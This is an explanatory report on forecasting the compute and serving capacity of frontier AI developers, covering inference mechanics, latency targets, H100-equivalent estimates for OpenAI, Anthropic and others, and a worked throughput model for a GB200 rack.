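# Forecasting compute and serving demand for frontier AI systems with formulas, simulation and testbeds

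## From a user's request to a number of chips

Serving, also called inference, is running a trained AI model for its users. Each time someone asks a chatbot a question, or a coding program requests its next step from a model, chips in a data centre process the text and compute a reply. These chips and their calculating power are called compute, which can be the largest expense for developers of frontier models (the most capable of their day). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Capacity also takes a long time to arrive. Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so it has to estimate how many chips a service will need long before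 the users arrive.

### One request, start to finish

Suppose a user pastes a long report into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The model reads and writes text in units called tokens, and 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 English words. This single call to the model is one request, with perhaps 8,000 input tokens for the report and question and 1,000 output tokens for the summary. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce, uses these same sizes as its standard for ordinary use. They are somewhat above the averages of about 6,000 input and 800 output tokens in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models.

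A large service runs many replicas, each a running copy of the model on its own chip or group of chips. Admission control first decides whether to accept the request, since an overloaded service may turn away low-priority traffic. A router then picks a replica. *Simulate Before You Scale* (Guhathakurta, Toslali and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in both steps, which is that they rely on periodic snapshots of how busy each replica is. If twenty requests arrive between two snapshots, a router that balances load can send all twenty to the replica that looked least busy in the last one.

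On the replica, the request waits in a queue, then goes through prefill, the stage that processes all 8,000 input tokens in parallel. Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill produces the first output token and the KV cache, a stored record of the tokens so far that the model rereads for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, a large open model, Epoch AI puts the KV cache of an 8,000-token prompt at about 280 megabytes.

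Decode produces the other 999 tokens one after another, and the user sees the summary appear as it does so. For each token, the chips read the model's weights (its learned numbers, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6) and the KV cache from memory, then do relatively little arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, therefore usually limits the speed of decode.

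A request's KV cache takes up memory for as long as the request runs, so memory also limits how many requests a replica can hold at once. When memory fills up, the replica drops some running requests and has to rebuild or reload their caches later, which adds load when the replica is already busy.

If the user asks a follow-up question, the new request begins with the same 8,000 tokens. A replica that still holds the KV cache for those tokens can skip most of the prefill, which is called prefix caching. *Cascade* (2026) describes this as moving the bottleneck for the repeated text from computation to memory retrieval. SemiAnalysis explains that a router should therefore send each conversation to a replica that already holds its prefix. This can unbalance the load, because popular prefixes draw traffic to the few replicas that hold them.

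### Many requests on one replica

A replica that decoded for one user at a time would leave most of its arithmetic capacity unused. In *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2024) found that when Mistral-7B, a small model, ran on a single Nvidia A100 chip, the operations that dominate the running time took nearly as long for one output token as for 128 input tokens. Batching requests recovers much of the unused capacity, because one fetch of the weights then serves every request in the batch. In the same measurements, decode throughput rose almost in proportion to the batch size, while prefill, which already kept the chip busy, gained little.

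Older serving software ran each batch until its last request finished. If one request needed 50 output tokens and another needed 1,000, the short request's slot did no useful work for 950 steps while other users waited. The Orca system introduced continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave the batch after any step. Nearly all modern serving software works this way, including vLLM, the most widely used open-source engine.

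With continuous batching, a new request with a very long prompt can stall everyone else's output, because all requests in a batch share one pass through the model and the pass lasts as long as its slowest part. Agrawal and colleagues recorded stalls of several seconds in the version of vLLM available at the time. They addressed this with chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces and processes each piece alongside the decoding of other requests. With a limit of 2,000 tokens per step, the 8,000-token report takes four steps, and other users' output slows slightly instead of stopping. On Mistral-7B, the new scheduler handled 2.6 times the load that vLLM could within the same latency limits. Chunked prefill has since become standard, and a forecasting tool that leaves it out can be badly inaccurate.

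### What counts as fast enough

Suppose the first token of the summary appears 0.8 seconds after the request arrives, and the last appears 20 seconds after the first. The 0.8 seconds, which includes any wait in the queue, is the time to first token (TTFT). The time per output token is the average gap between tokens, here 20 seconds divided by 999 gaps, or about 20 milliseconds. That is about 50 tokens a second.

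A latency target, often called a service-level objective or SLO, is the maximum delay a provider promises. People disagree widely about what to promise. *Towards Resource-Efficient Serverless LLM Inference with SLINFER* (2025) asks for a first token within a few seconds and then for text faster than a person reads, which it puts at about 250 tokens a minute. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, more than eight times that reading speed, based on spot checks of what commercial services deliver. Both may be right for different users, since a person reading a story needs far less speed than a programmer waiting for an agent to get through a long file.

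Averages hide the slowest requests, so engineers also quote the P99, the value that 99% of requests stay below. If 990 of 1,000 requests get a first token within two seconds, the P99 is two seconds, whether the other ten waited three seconds or three minutes. MLPerf, the industry's standard speed benchmark, applies the same idea to output speed. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, 99% of tokens must meet or beat the stated rate. The load a system can carry within its targets has several names, including capacity and, in *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025), goodput. For most planning, this measure is more useful than raw speed, because late tokens don't help the person waiting much. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, expresses it as the number of coding agents a system can sustain per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

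### Four quantities that people confuse

Getting from a claim about tokens to one about chips takes at least three conversions, though the two often appear together as if one followed from the other.

Forecasters usually count a developer's compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, 1,979 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI rents virtually all of this compute from cloud companies.

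Only part of that compute serves users. The rest goes to training, experiments and staff use of the models. Tom's Hardware calculated from Anthropic's stock-market filing that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. That figure leaves out people who use Claude for free. Adding the outlet's upper estimate for them, $640 million, raises the maximum to about 34%. The split can also change within a day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Anthropic trained models on a portion of Amazon's Project Rainier chips in the evening and paused those runs by day, when users came back. Most of Rainier's chips were running inference at the time. That is a larger share than 27%, but Rainier is one site, the 27% is a share of all compute spending,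 and Anthropic's filing classifies its internal use of Claude as research.

The tokens per second that the serving share can produce depend heavily on what users send. Epoch AI estimated that if all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 ran only Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens per request and 500 million with 128,000, a 40-fold difference. Serving capacity and compute can also grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold, so scaling tokens by H100e would have missed more than half of the increase.

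The last quantity is the number of tokens users ask for. Google recently said it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second, very likely input and output together. If its requests averaged 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, only about 130 million of those would be output tokens, and comparing the full 1.2 billion with the 20 billion above would be off by a factor of nine. A count of tokens served can also understate demand, because it leaves out requests that users gave up on or never sent. Anthropic told prospective investors that customer demand exceeded the compute available, and it has cut usage quotas at peak hours.

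### One daily total, 80 chips or 976

A token count alone is not enough to determine how many chips a service needs, as a toy example shows. Suppose users receive 8.64 billion output tokens a day. That averages 100,000 tokens a second, or 100 requests a second at 1,000 output tokens each. If a replica uses eight chips and produces 10,000 output tokens a second when prompts are 8,000 tokens long and latency doesn't matter, ten replicas, or 80 chips, would cover the average.

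Users are most active during working hours, though. If traffic in the busiest hour is twice the daily average, the service needs twenty replicas for that hour, however low demand falls overnight.

Next the company decides to promise faster replies. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* reports preview MLPerf results for the model DeepSeek-R1 on one rack of 72 Vera Rubin chips. With no limit on delay, the rack produced 1.18 million tokens a second. Requiring the first token within 2 seconds and later ones within 80 milliseconds of each other barely reduced output. Tightening the limits to 1.5 seconds and 15 milliseconds cut it to 0.65 million, about 55% of the unrestricted rate, so a tight limit can nearly double the number of chips needed. The same reduction leaves the toy replica with 5,500 tokens a second.

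Finally, the users start using coding agents, and the typical prompt grows from 8,000 tokens to 25,000. Epoch AI estimates that the same change cuts the output of the world's chips from 20 billion tokens a second to 6 billion. Applying the same ratio, the toy replica keeps 30% of its output.

| The toy service, with each change added to the last | Output tokens/s per replica | Output tokens/s needed | Replicas | Chips |
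|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even traffic, 8,000-token prompts, relaxed speed | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 80 |
| Busiest hour at twice the average | 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 | 160 |
| Faster replies promised | 5,500 | 200,000 | 37 | 296 |
| Prompts of 25,000 tokens | 1,650 | 200,000 | 122 | 976 |

The daily total of output tokens is the same in every row. Multiplying the ratios gives only a crude estimate, because they come from different models and machines and would not combine so neatly in practice. It also underestimates the chips needed, because every row assumes the replicas run at full capacity. A service run that way has no spare capacity for a sudden rush of requests, so queues form and P99 latency rises.

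### What forecasters ask, and how they answer

Some forecasters estimate how many tokens the world's chips could serve, while an operator estimates how many chips one service needs to meet its service commitments in the busiest hour. Both then want to know when capacity will run short. Epoch AI estimated that a worldwide shortage was near or had already begun, with supply growing about 3.4-fold a year and rough proxies for demand growing about tenfold, though it called the estimates highly uncertain.

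Four kinds of method can answer these questions. A closed-form estimate puts a few specifications, such as a chip's memory bandwidth, into a formula, without stepping through time. A queueing formula also estimates how long requests wait when they arrive irregularly; *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) applies this approach to replicas with continuous batching. A discrete-event simulation steps from one event to the next, such as an arrival or a finished batch, and tracks every request. A testbed is a small real deployment that engineers measure to predict how a larger one would behave.

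Guhathakurta and colleagues used four planning tools to plan the same small deployment, then built what each tool recommended. The deployment had to serve Llama-2-70B, an open model, on Nvidia H100 GPUs at 5 requests a second, with an average TTFT of no more than 300 milliseconds. The recommendations ranged from two GPUs to eight. BLIS did best, but that result calls for some caution because BLIS is their own simulator and they tested only one model and one kind of traffic. Three of the tools recommended four GPUs, and comparing those deployments is the most instructive part of the study, whichever tool was best. One replica spread over all four GPUs, with a batch limit of 64 requests, had an average TTFT of 96 milliseconds. Two replicas on two GPUs each averaged 732 milliseconds. One replica on four GPUs with a batch limit of eight, recommended by a closed-form tool that ignored queueing,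 averaged almost eight minutes. About 28 requests were in progress at any moment, so most of them were waiting in the queue, and fewer than half finished before the 30-minute deadline.

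## How much computing power an AI developer has

Estimating how many users an AI company could serve requires knowing its total compute, which companies seldom state in chips. OpenAI describes its capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. Anthropic's stock-market filing lists four families of chips but, as Tom's Hardware noted, gives neither the split between them nor a figure in gigawatts. Outsiders therefore estimate total compute from power, spending, chip sales and satellite images. The AI Chip Users model, which Epoch AI first published in September 2026, does this for five developers, using the evidence available for each.

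### From gigawatts to H100e

OpenAI is the simplest case because it disclosed its own capacity, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for several possible errors in the last figure before converting it into chips. Rounding matters least, since the true value could be up to 50 megawatts (MW) above or below 1,900 MW but is more likely to be near the middle of that range, so the adjustment is usually less than 2%.

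What OpenAI meant by "power" matters more. It could be IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment, or facility power, which includes cooling and is 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability to IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes it and partly because the other reading leaves OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e, which seems too few. Epoch AI also adjusts for possible error in OpenAI's own total, which it treats as slightly more likely to be too low than too high. The median adjustments are 0.99 for the definition of power and 1.04 for accuracy, so the estimate is 1,900 MW × 0.99 × 1.04, or about 1,950 MW of IT power.

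The next step divides that power among types of chip. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity it added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, allowing half a quarter to two quarters for installation. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 watts each, the H100s would account for 60% of the power. The estimate for a company that added 100 MW that year would then be 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s, or 40,000 of each.

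The total is then

H100e = IT power × the sum, over chip types, of (share of power × H100e per chip ÷ watts per chip)

Each chip's wattage includes its share of the server and about 14% more for other IT equipment. An H100 takes 1,453 watts and counts as 1 H100e. A GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation, takes 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e with H100s or about 1,210 with GB200s. OpenAI would have 1.34 million H100e if all 1,950 MW went to H100s, and 2.36 million if it all went to GB200s. The installation lag affects the answer because Nvidia began selling Blackwell around the end of 2024, so a longer lag leaves OpenAI with fewer of the efficient chips.

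Epoch AI's median mix has about three H100-generation chips for every two Blackwells. That gives 945 H100 equivalents per megawatt, or 1.84 million in total. The full model also includes A100s, which do less arithmetic per watt, and its total is 1.74 million.

A computer repeats this calculation many times, each time drawing every uncertain input from a probability distribution. The lag might be 0.7 quarters in one run and 1.6 in the next. The 1.74 million figure is the median of the results, and 90% of them fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million. That interval includes only the uncertainties Epoch AI modeled. For example, if OpenAI got Blackwell chips sooner than Nvidia's other customers did, its fleet would be more efficient than the sales mix implies, and the lag only partly accounts for that.

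### Checking against the cloud bill

OpenAI rents its chips, so its computing capacity can also be estimated from its spending. Press reports put its cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the annual rate of spending at the end of each year and divides it by the price of renting one H100e for a year (8,760 hours). For the end of 2025 this gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The central estimate is within 6% of the one from power. This agreement is reassuring because the two estimates share little evidence, but the interval is wide enough that such a close match is partly luck.

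The estimates from spending and power agree less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000 H100e respectively. The most likely weak point is the conversion of annual spending into a rate on one day. If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly through the annual totals for 2024 and 2025, its rate at the end of 2024 was about $10.2 billion a year, enough to rent about 506,000 H100e at an illustrative $2.30 per H100e-hour. If most of the growth came later in 2025 and the rate at the turn of the year was only $8 billion, the same price gives about 400,000, close to the power estimate. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which path its spending took.

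Rounding to 0.6 GW could make the 2024 estimate from power wrong by 8%, but that is too small to explain the gap of a third between it and the estimate from spending. The intervals overlap widely (297,000 to 773,000 for spending and 276,000 to 485,000 for power). Epoch AI prefers the estimate from power because OpenAI stated its year-end capacity directly, and that preference seems right.

### Anthropic, where the evidence conflicts

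The main figure for Anthropic's power capacity comes from its chief rival, OpenAI. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (Kim) describes a memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about 75% of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI was trying to persuade investors that it had the lead, so any bias would probably make Anthropic look smaller. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's.

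Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper or less efficient, or that the two figures may use different accounting. Late growth and cheap chips could explain most of the gap. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on compute in 2024, and if its spending grew smoothly in line with the 2024 and 2025 totals, it reached a rate of nearly $11 billion a year by the end of 2025. That is consistent with reports that it spent about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At the year-end rate, Anthropic would have needed a price of about $1.03 per H100e-hour to pay for the 1.19 million H100e in Epoch AI's estimate.

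A dollar per H100e-hour is low compared with long contracts for Nvidia chips, which cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025. But Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. According to Epoch AI's data on chip prices, Trainium2 offered more than four times as much arithmetic per dollar of chip cost as an H100 in late 2025, and Google's TPU v6e nearly six times as much. A dollar an hour is therefore plausible, but it isn't established, because Amazon and Google can keep some of that saving as profit.

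For its 2025 estimate, Epoch AI uses the memo's power figure with a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW and assumes that Trainium2 accounts for about 52% of the power. Trainium2 supplies about 754 H100e per megawatt and the rest of the fleet about 977, so the weighted average is roughly 865. Multiplying this by 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

Nobody outside the company knows the Trainium share, but it has little effect on the estimate. Raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the median by only about 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million, because Trainium2 is only 23% less efficient per megawatt than the other chips. The uncertainty from total power is several times larger.

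Known chips give a lower bound consistent with the estimate. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e. Albergotti reported in October 2025 that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips across three states, which would be about 660,000 H100e. Anthropic also rents many Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

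Its growth rate is less certain. Epoch AI had no power figure for the end of 2024, so it used spending instead. Dividing $3.58 billion a year by $1.95 an hour and 8,760 hours gives 209,000 H100e. Comparing that with 1.19 million suggests nearly sixfold growth in 2025, but the two estimates come from different methods, and OpenAI's 2024 figures show how far those can diverge.

### What counts as a developer's compute

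"Used" in these estimates means available for use. A chip that a developer rents but leaves idle overnight still counts, and Epoch AI does not try to estimate utilisation.

It is harder to decide whether to count the chips that Microsoft, Amazon and Google use to run a developer's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, at roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute behind Microsoft's versions of its models and booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves it out. Including it could add up to roughly 25% to OpenAI's total, which the September documentation treats as a high estimate. An earlier Epoch AI article, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), gave about 25% as the likely addition and 50% as the upper bound.

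Counting Microsoft's chips in OpenAI's total changes the comparison between the companies. On Epoch AI's default figures, Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but if Microsoft's share adds 25% to OpenAI's total, the ratio drops to about 55%. An estimate of how many GPT tokens the world can buy should include Microsoft's chips, but a forecast of how much compute OpenAI could move from serving to research should exclude them, since OpenAI may have no control over them.

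Another problem is that the AI labs at Google and Meta share chips with the rest of their companies. Epoch AI therefore starts with the parent company's chips and estimates the lab's share. For Google DeepMind, it starts with Google's 4.98 million H100e and assumes that 69% were installed and running. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall, which comes to 1.58 million H100e. Using the same approach, it estimates that Meta's lab gets about half of Meta's chips, with the rest going mostly to the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

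These shares are largely judgement, and some of the evidence conflicts. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind alone took about 40% of Google's compute. With the compute that serves Gemini to consumers added, DeepMind could use more than the half of Google's compute that is outside the cloud business, which would leave nothing for Google's other products.

| Developer | Median at end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
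|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a rough share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a rough share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Chip counts at its Colossus data centres |

The order at the top is uncertain, since DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's.

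The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold around 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but some were still in transit or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter and about 12 million if it took two. OpenAI's share was therefore 10% to 15%. The five developers' combined share is 38% if 16 million were running and 51% if 12 million were, but a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, so together they probably had less than half. The rest of the world's compute serves smaller developers, openly released models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, and other uses.

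The estimates stop at the end of 2025, and spending has risen a lot since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, well above its reported cloud bill for the whole of 2025. Epoch AI has no formal estimate of either company's chips for the end of 2026.

### Dividing it between research and users

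Almost all the evidence on how developers divide their compute is in dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, and gave research a larger share in 2024. Research here includes training, but most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce a released model.

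For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI relied on press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and had a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies that serving cost $2.7 billion. This method treats every cost of serving as compute, but the training and serving figures add up to the $6.8 billion bill reported separately. Figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are more reliable because the companies had to publish their accounts when they listed their shares, though both are much smaller than the American developers.

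| Company and period | Research and training | Serving | Serving as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | at most 34% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
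| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell in 2026, even though it served far more of them. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the cost of serving them rose 2.3-fold while total compute spending rose 3.8-fold. The low share does not indicate weak demand, because Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between serving and other uses.

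Converting these shares into chip counts also requires assuming that a dollar buys the same compute for research as for serving. On that assumption, OpenAI had around 870,000 H100e for serving at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had around 480,000. Either figure could be far off if the company uses its newest chips for one kind of work and its cheapest for the other.

Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, and a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) said it does this to save money. Its serving capacity at two in the afternoon may therefore be well above the annual average, but the company can borrow only the chips that its training runs can spare.

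Research and customer serving are also becoming harder to separate. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Running those agents takes the same prefill and decode work as serving a customer, but the cost is counted as research. A forecaster who looks only at the cost of serving customers will therefore undercount the hardware producing tokens.

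### Where H100e misleads

H100e measures peak arithmetic, which is a reasonable guide to prefill speed, but it leaves out memory bandwidth, which usually limits decode speed. The H100 and its successor, the H200, each count as 1 H100e, although according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the H200 has 141 GB of memory and reads it at 4.8 TB/s, while the H100 has 80 GB and reads it at 3.35 TB/s. The H200 can therefore hold more requests at once and decode about 40% faster when bandwidth is the limit.

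The gap is wider for coding agents, whose requests carry very long histories. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared chips using Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. According to the Russian trade article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens already in the KV cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. Memory size, memory bandwidth, the speed of links between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic affect the score.

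On this index, one GB300, a later Blackwell chip, has eight times the capacity of an H200, but it counts as 2.53 H100e. A developer with a million H100e could have a million H200s or about 395,000 GB300s, and by the index the GB300s would have 3.2 times as much capacity to serve agents. Blackwell chips accounted for 50% of the arithmetic capacity and about 73% of the capacity to serve agents of all AI chips sold by mid-2026.

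The index estimates what the hardware could do and does not account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it on the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. If an H200 came closer to its prediction, the real advantage would be smaller, perhaps 1.6-fold in the example above. The index also describes one demanding workload, and the same chips would rank differently for a chatbot answering short questions. Estimating serving capacity from a developer's H100e total therefore requires at least a breakdown by chip type. Anthropic, which has the more varied fleet of the two large renters, has not published one.

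## How many tokens a rack of chips can produce

How many tokens a chip can produce depends largely on how fast it does arithmetic and how fast it reads memory, and its specification sheet lists both speeds. In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI started with one GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips joined by fast links, and then scaled up to every such rack in the world. The rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, or about half as many at 8 bits. It has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory and reads it at 576 terabytes a second.

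In the estimate, the whole rack acts as one replica of Kimi K2.6, and every request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, but it uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. This greatly reduces arithmetic but reduces memory traffic much less, because different tokens use different weights and a large batch uses nearly all 500 gigabytes of them.

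For each stage, Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic and the memory transfers would each take, then uses the longer time. This is usually more accurate than adding the two because a chip can load the weights for one layer of the model while it computes the previous one.

### Timing one batch

Prefill needs a multiplication and an addition for each active weight, so 64 billion operations per input token and 512 trillion for the whole prompt. The rack does that in 0.71 milliseconds. Attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, adds 2 × 256 × 8,000 operations for each of the model's 64 attention heads in each of its 61 layers. That comes to 16 billion operations per token, or 0.36 ms for the prompt at 8-bit speed. The total is 1.07 ms per request, which Epoch AI rounds to 1. (A token only attends to earlier tokens, 4,000 of them on average, so software that skips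 the rest would need about 0.9 ms.)

Memory bandwidth is not the bottleneck at this stage. Reading the weights once for the whole batch takes 0.87 ms, and writing each request's 280-megabyte KV cache takes 0.0005 ms.

In decode, by contrast, reading memory takes longer than arithmetic. The chips reread the weights for every output token, and 1,000 readings take 868 ms whether the batch holds one request or a thousand. They also reread each request's KV cache 1,000 times, which adds about 0.5 ms per request. The arithmetic for one request's 1,000 output tokens takes only about 0.3 ms, with 0.09 ms for the weights and 0.19 ms for attention.

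| Time for a batch of B requests | Arithmetic (ms) | Memory (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens each | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens each | 0.3 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

Attention takes that much of the decode arithmetic because Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores the KV cache in compressed form. Working directly on the compressed cache roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic, but the cache takes up only about 35 kilobytes per token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) puts the cache of Mistral Large 2, which uses a more conventional design, at about 360 kilobytes per token.

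### Where a bigger batch stops helping

With chunked prefill, the rack can do the prefill arithmetic for new requests while decode is waiting on memory. The time for a whole cycle is then the larger of total arithmetic and total memory time:

cycle time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) ms

The rack produces 1,000 × B output tokens per cycle, where B is the number of requests in the batch. With 100 requests, memory takes 919 ms and arithmetic takes 150 ms, so the cycle takes 919 ms and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. Doubling the batch to 200 nearly doubles the output. Memory and arithmetic take equal time at 869 requests, where a cycle takes 1.3 seconds and the rack produces 667,000 tokens per second. Adding requests beyond 869 produces no more tokens per second and makes every user wait longer.

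The 1.5 in the formula is 1 ms for prefill plus 0.5 ms for decode, but Epoch AI's own derivation gives 0.3 ms for decode arithmetic. The 0.5 matches the memory figure and was probably copied from it by mistake. With 0.3, the crossover moves to 1,086 requests and the ceiling rises about 15%, to 769,000 tokens a second.

Epoch AI also gives two different totals for the rack, 610,000 and 640,000 tokens a second, both below 667,000. Its full calculation treats attention separately, which would lower the result, because chunked prefill overlaps neatly only for the rest of the arithmetic. The 610,000 figure fits the uncalibrated world total of 36 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI counted 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, which have 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed, and 610,000 × (27,000 + 1.5 × 21,000) is 35.7 billion. Using 640,000 gives 37.4 billion. The 5% difference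 between the two totals is small compared with the corrections that real hardware requires.

### Speculative decoding

Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each pass still reads the weights and the KV caches once, but it can yield several tokens. If the main model accepts each guess with probability a, and the draft model makes g guesses, Erdil's formula for the average yield is

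tokens per pass = (1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a)

With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, speculative decoding gives 2.95 tokens per pass. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% among the Llama models, so the threefold gain in decode speed that Epoch AI assumes is reasonable.

The effect of that gain on total output depends on the batch size. Dividing the memory side of the cycle formula by three lowers the crossover from 869 requests to about 220. A rack with 100 requests produces three times as many tokens, but a rack with 869 produces no more than before because arithmetic already limited its output. Epoch AI estimates an overall gain of 1.6 to 2 times. Rejected guesses also require arithmetic, so the technique could slightly reduce output at very large batch sizes.

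*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that the gains from speculative decoding shrink as batches grow. In NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark*, adding speculative decoding on 24 GB200 chips raised throughput from about 1,700 to 4,000 tokens a second per chip. But NVIDIA also tripled the number of simultaneous requests between those two runs, so the whole increase can't be attributed to speculative decoding.

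### Fitting the formula to real machines

At the crossover, the formula predicts that 869 users would each receive 767 tokens a second, far faster than any such service runs. Epoch AI therefore adjusted the formula using InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on real machines. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, every result comes from a public script with public logs, so anyone with the hardware can repeat it.

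Epoch AI fitted three parameters to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture. The fit minimised the median error in predicted time to first token and time per output token. The fitted values were 65% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed, 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and a fixed delay of 5 ms per step. Before the fit, the predictions were five times too high on average.

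Yet the same adjustment lowered Epoch AI's figure for a full rack only from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. Putting the three parameters into the cycle formula shows why.

| Requests in progress | Specifications only | With speculative decoding | With fitted efficiencies | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 326,000 | 12,000 | 37,000 |
| 869 | 667,000 | 667,000 | 93,000 | 237,000 |
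| 2,000 | 667,000 | 667,000 | 178,000 | 318,000 |
| 10,000 | 667,000 | 667,000 | 356,000 | 404,000 |

(Output tokens per second for one rack, using Epoch AI's rounded terms, three tokens per pass for speculative decoding and no cost for rejected guesses.)

With 100 requests, the fitted formula gives about a ninth of the ideal output, because the 5 ms delay and the poor memory efficiency dominate. With 10,000 requests, arithmetic dominates, and losing 35% of it reduces output much less. The last cell nearly matches Epoch AI's 400,000 and implies about 40 tokens a second for each user, close to the minimum of 35 that Epoch AI requires. Reaching the headline figure therefore takes roughly 10,000 simultaneous requests on every rack.

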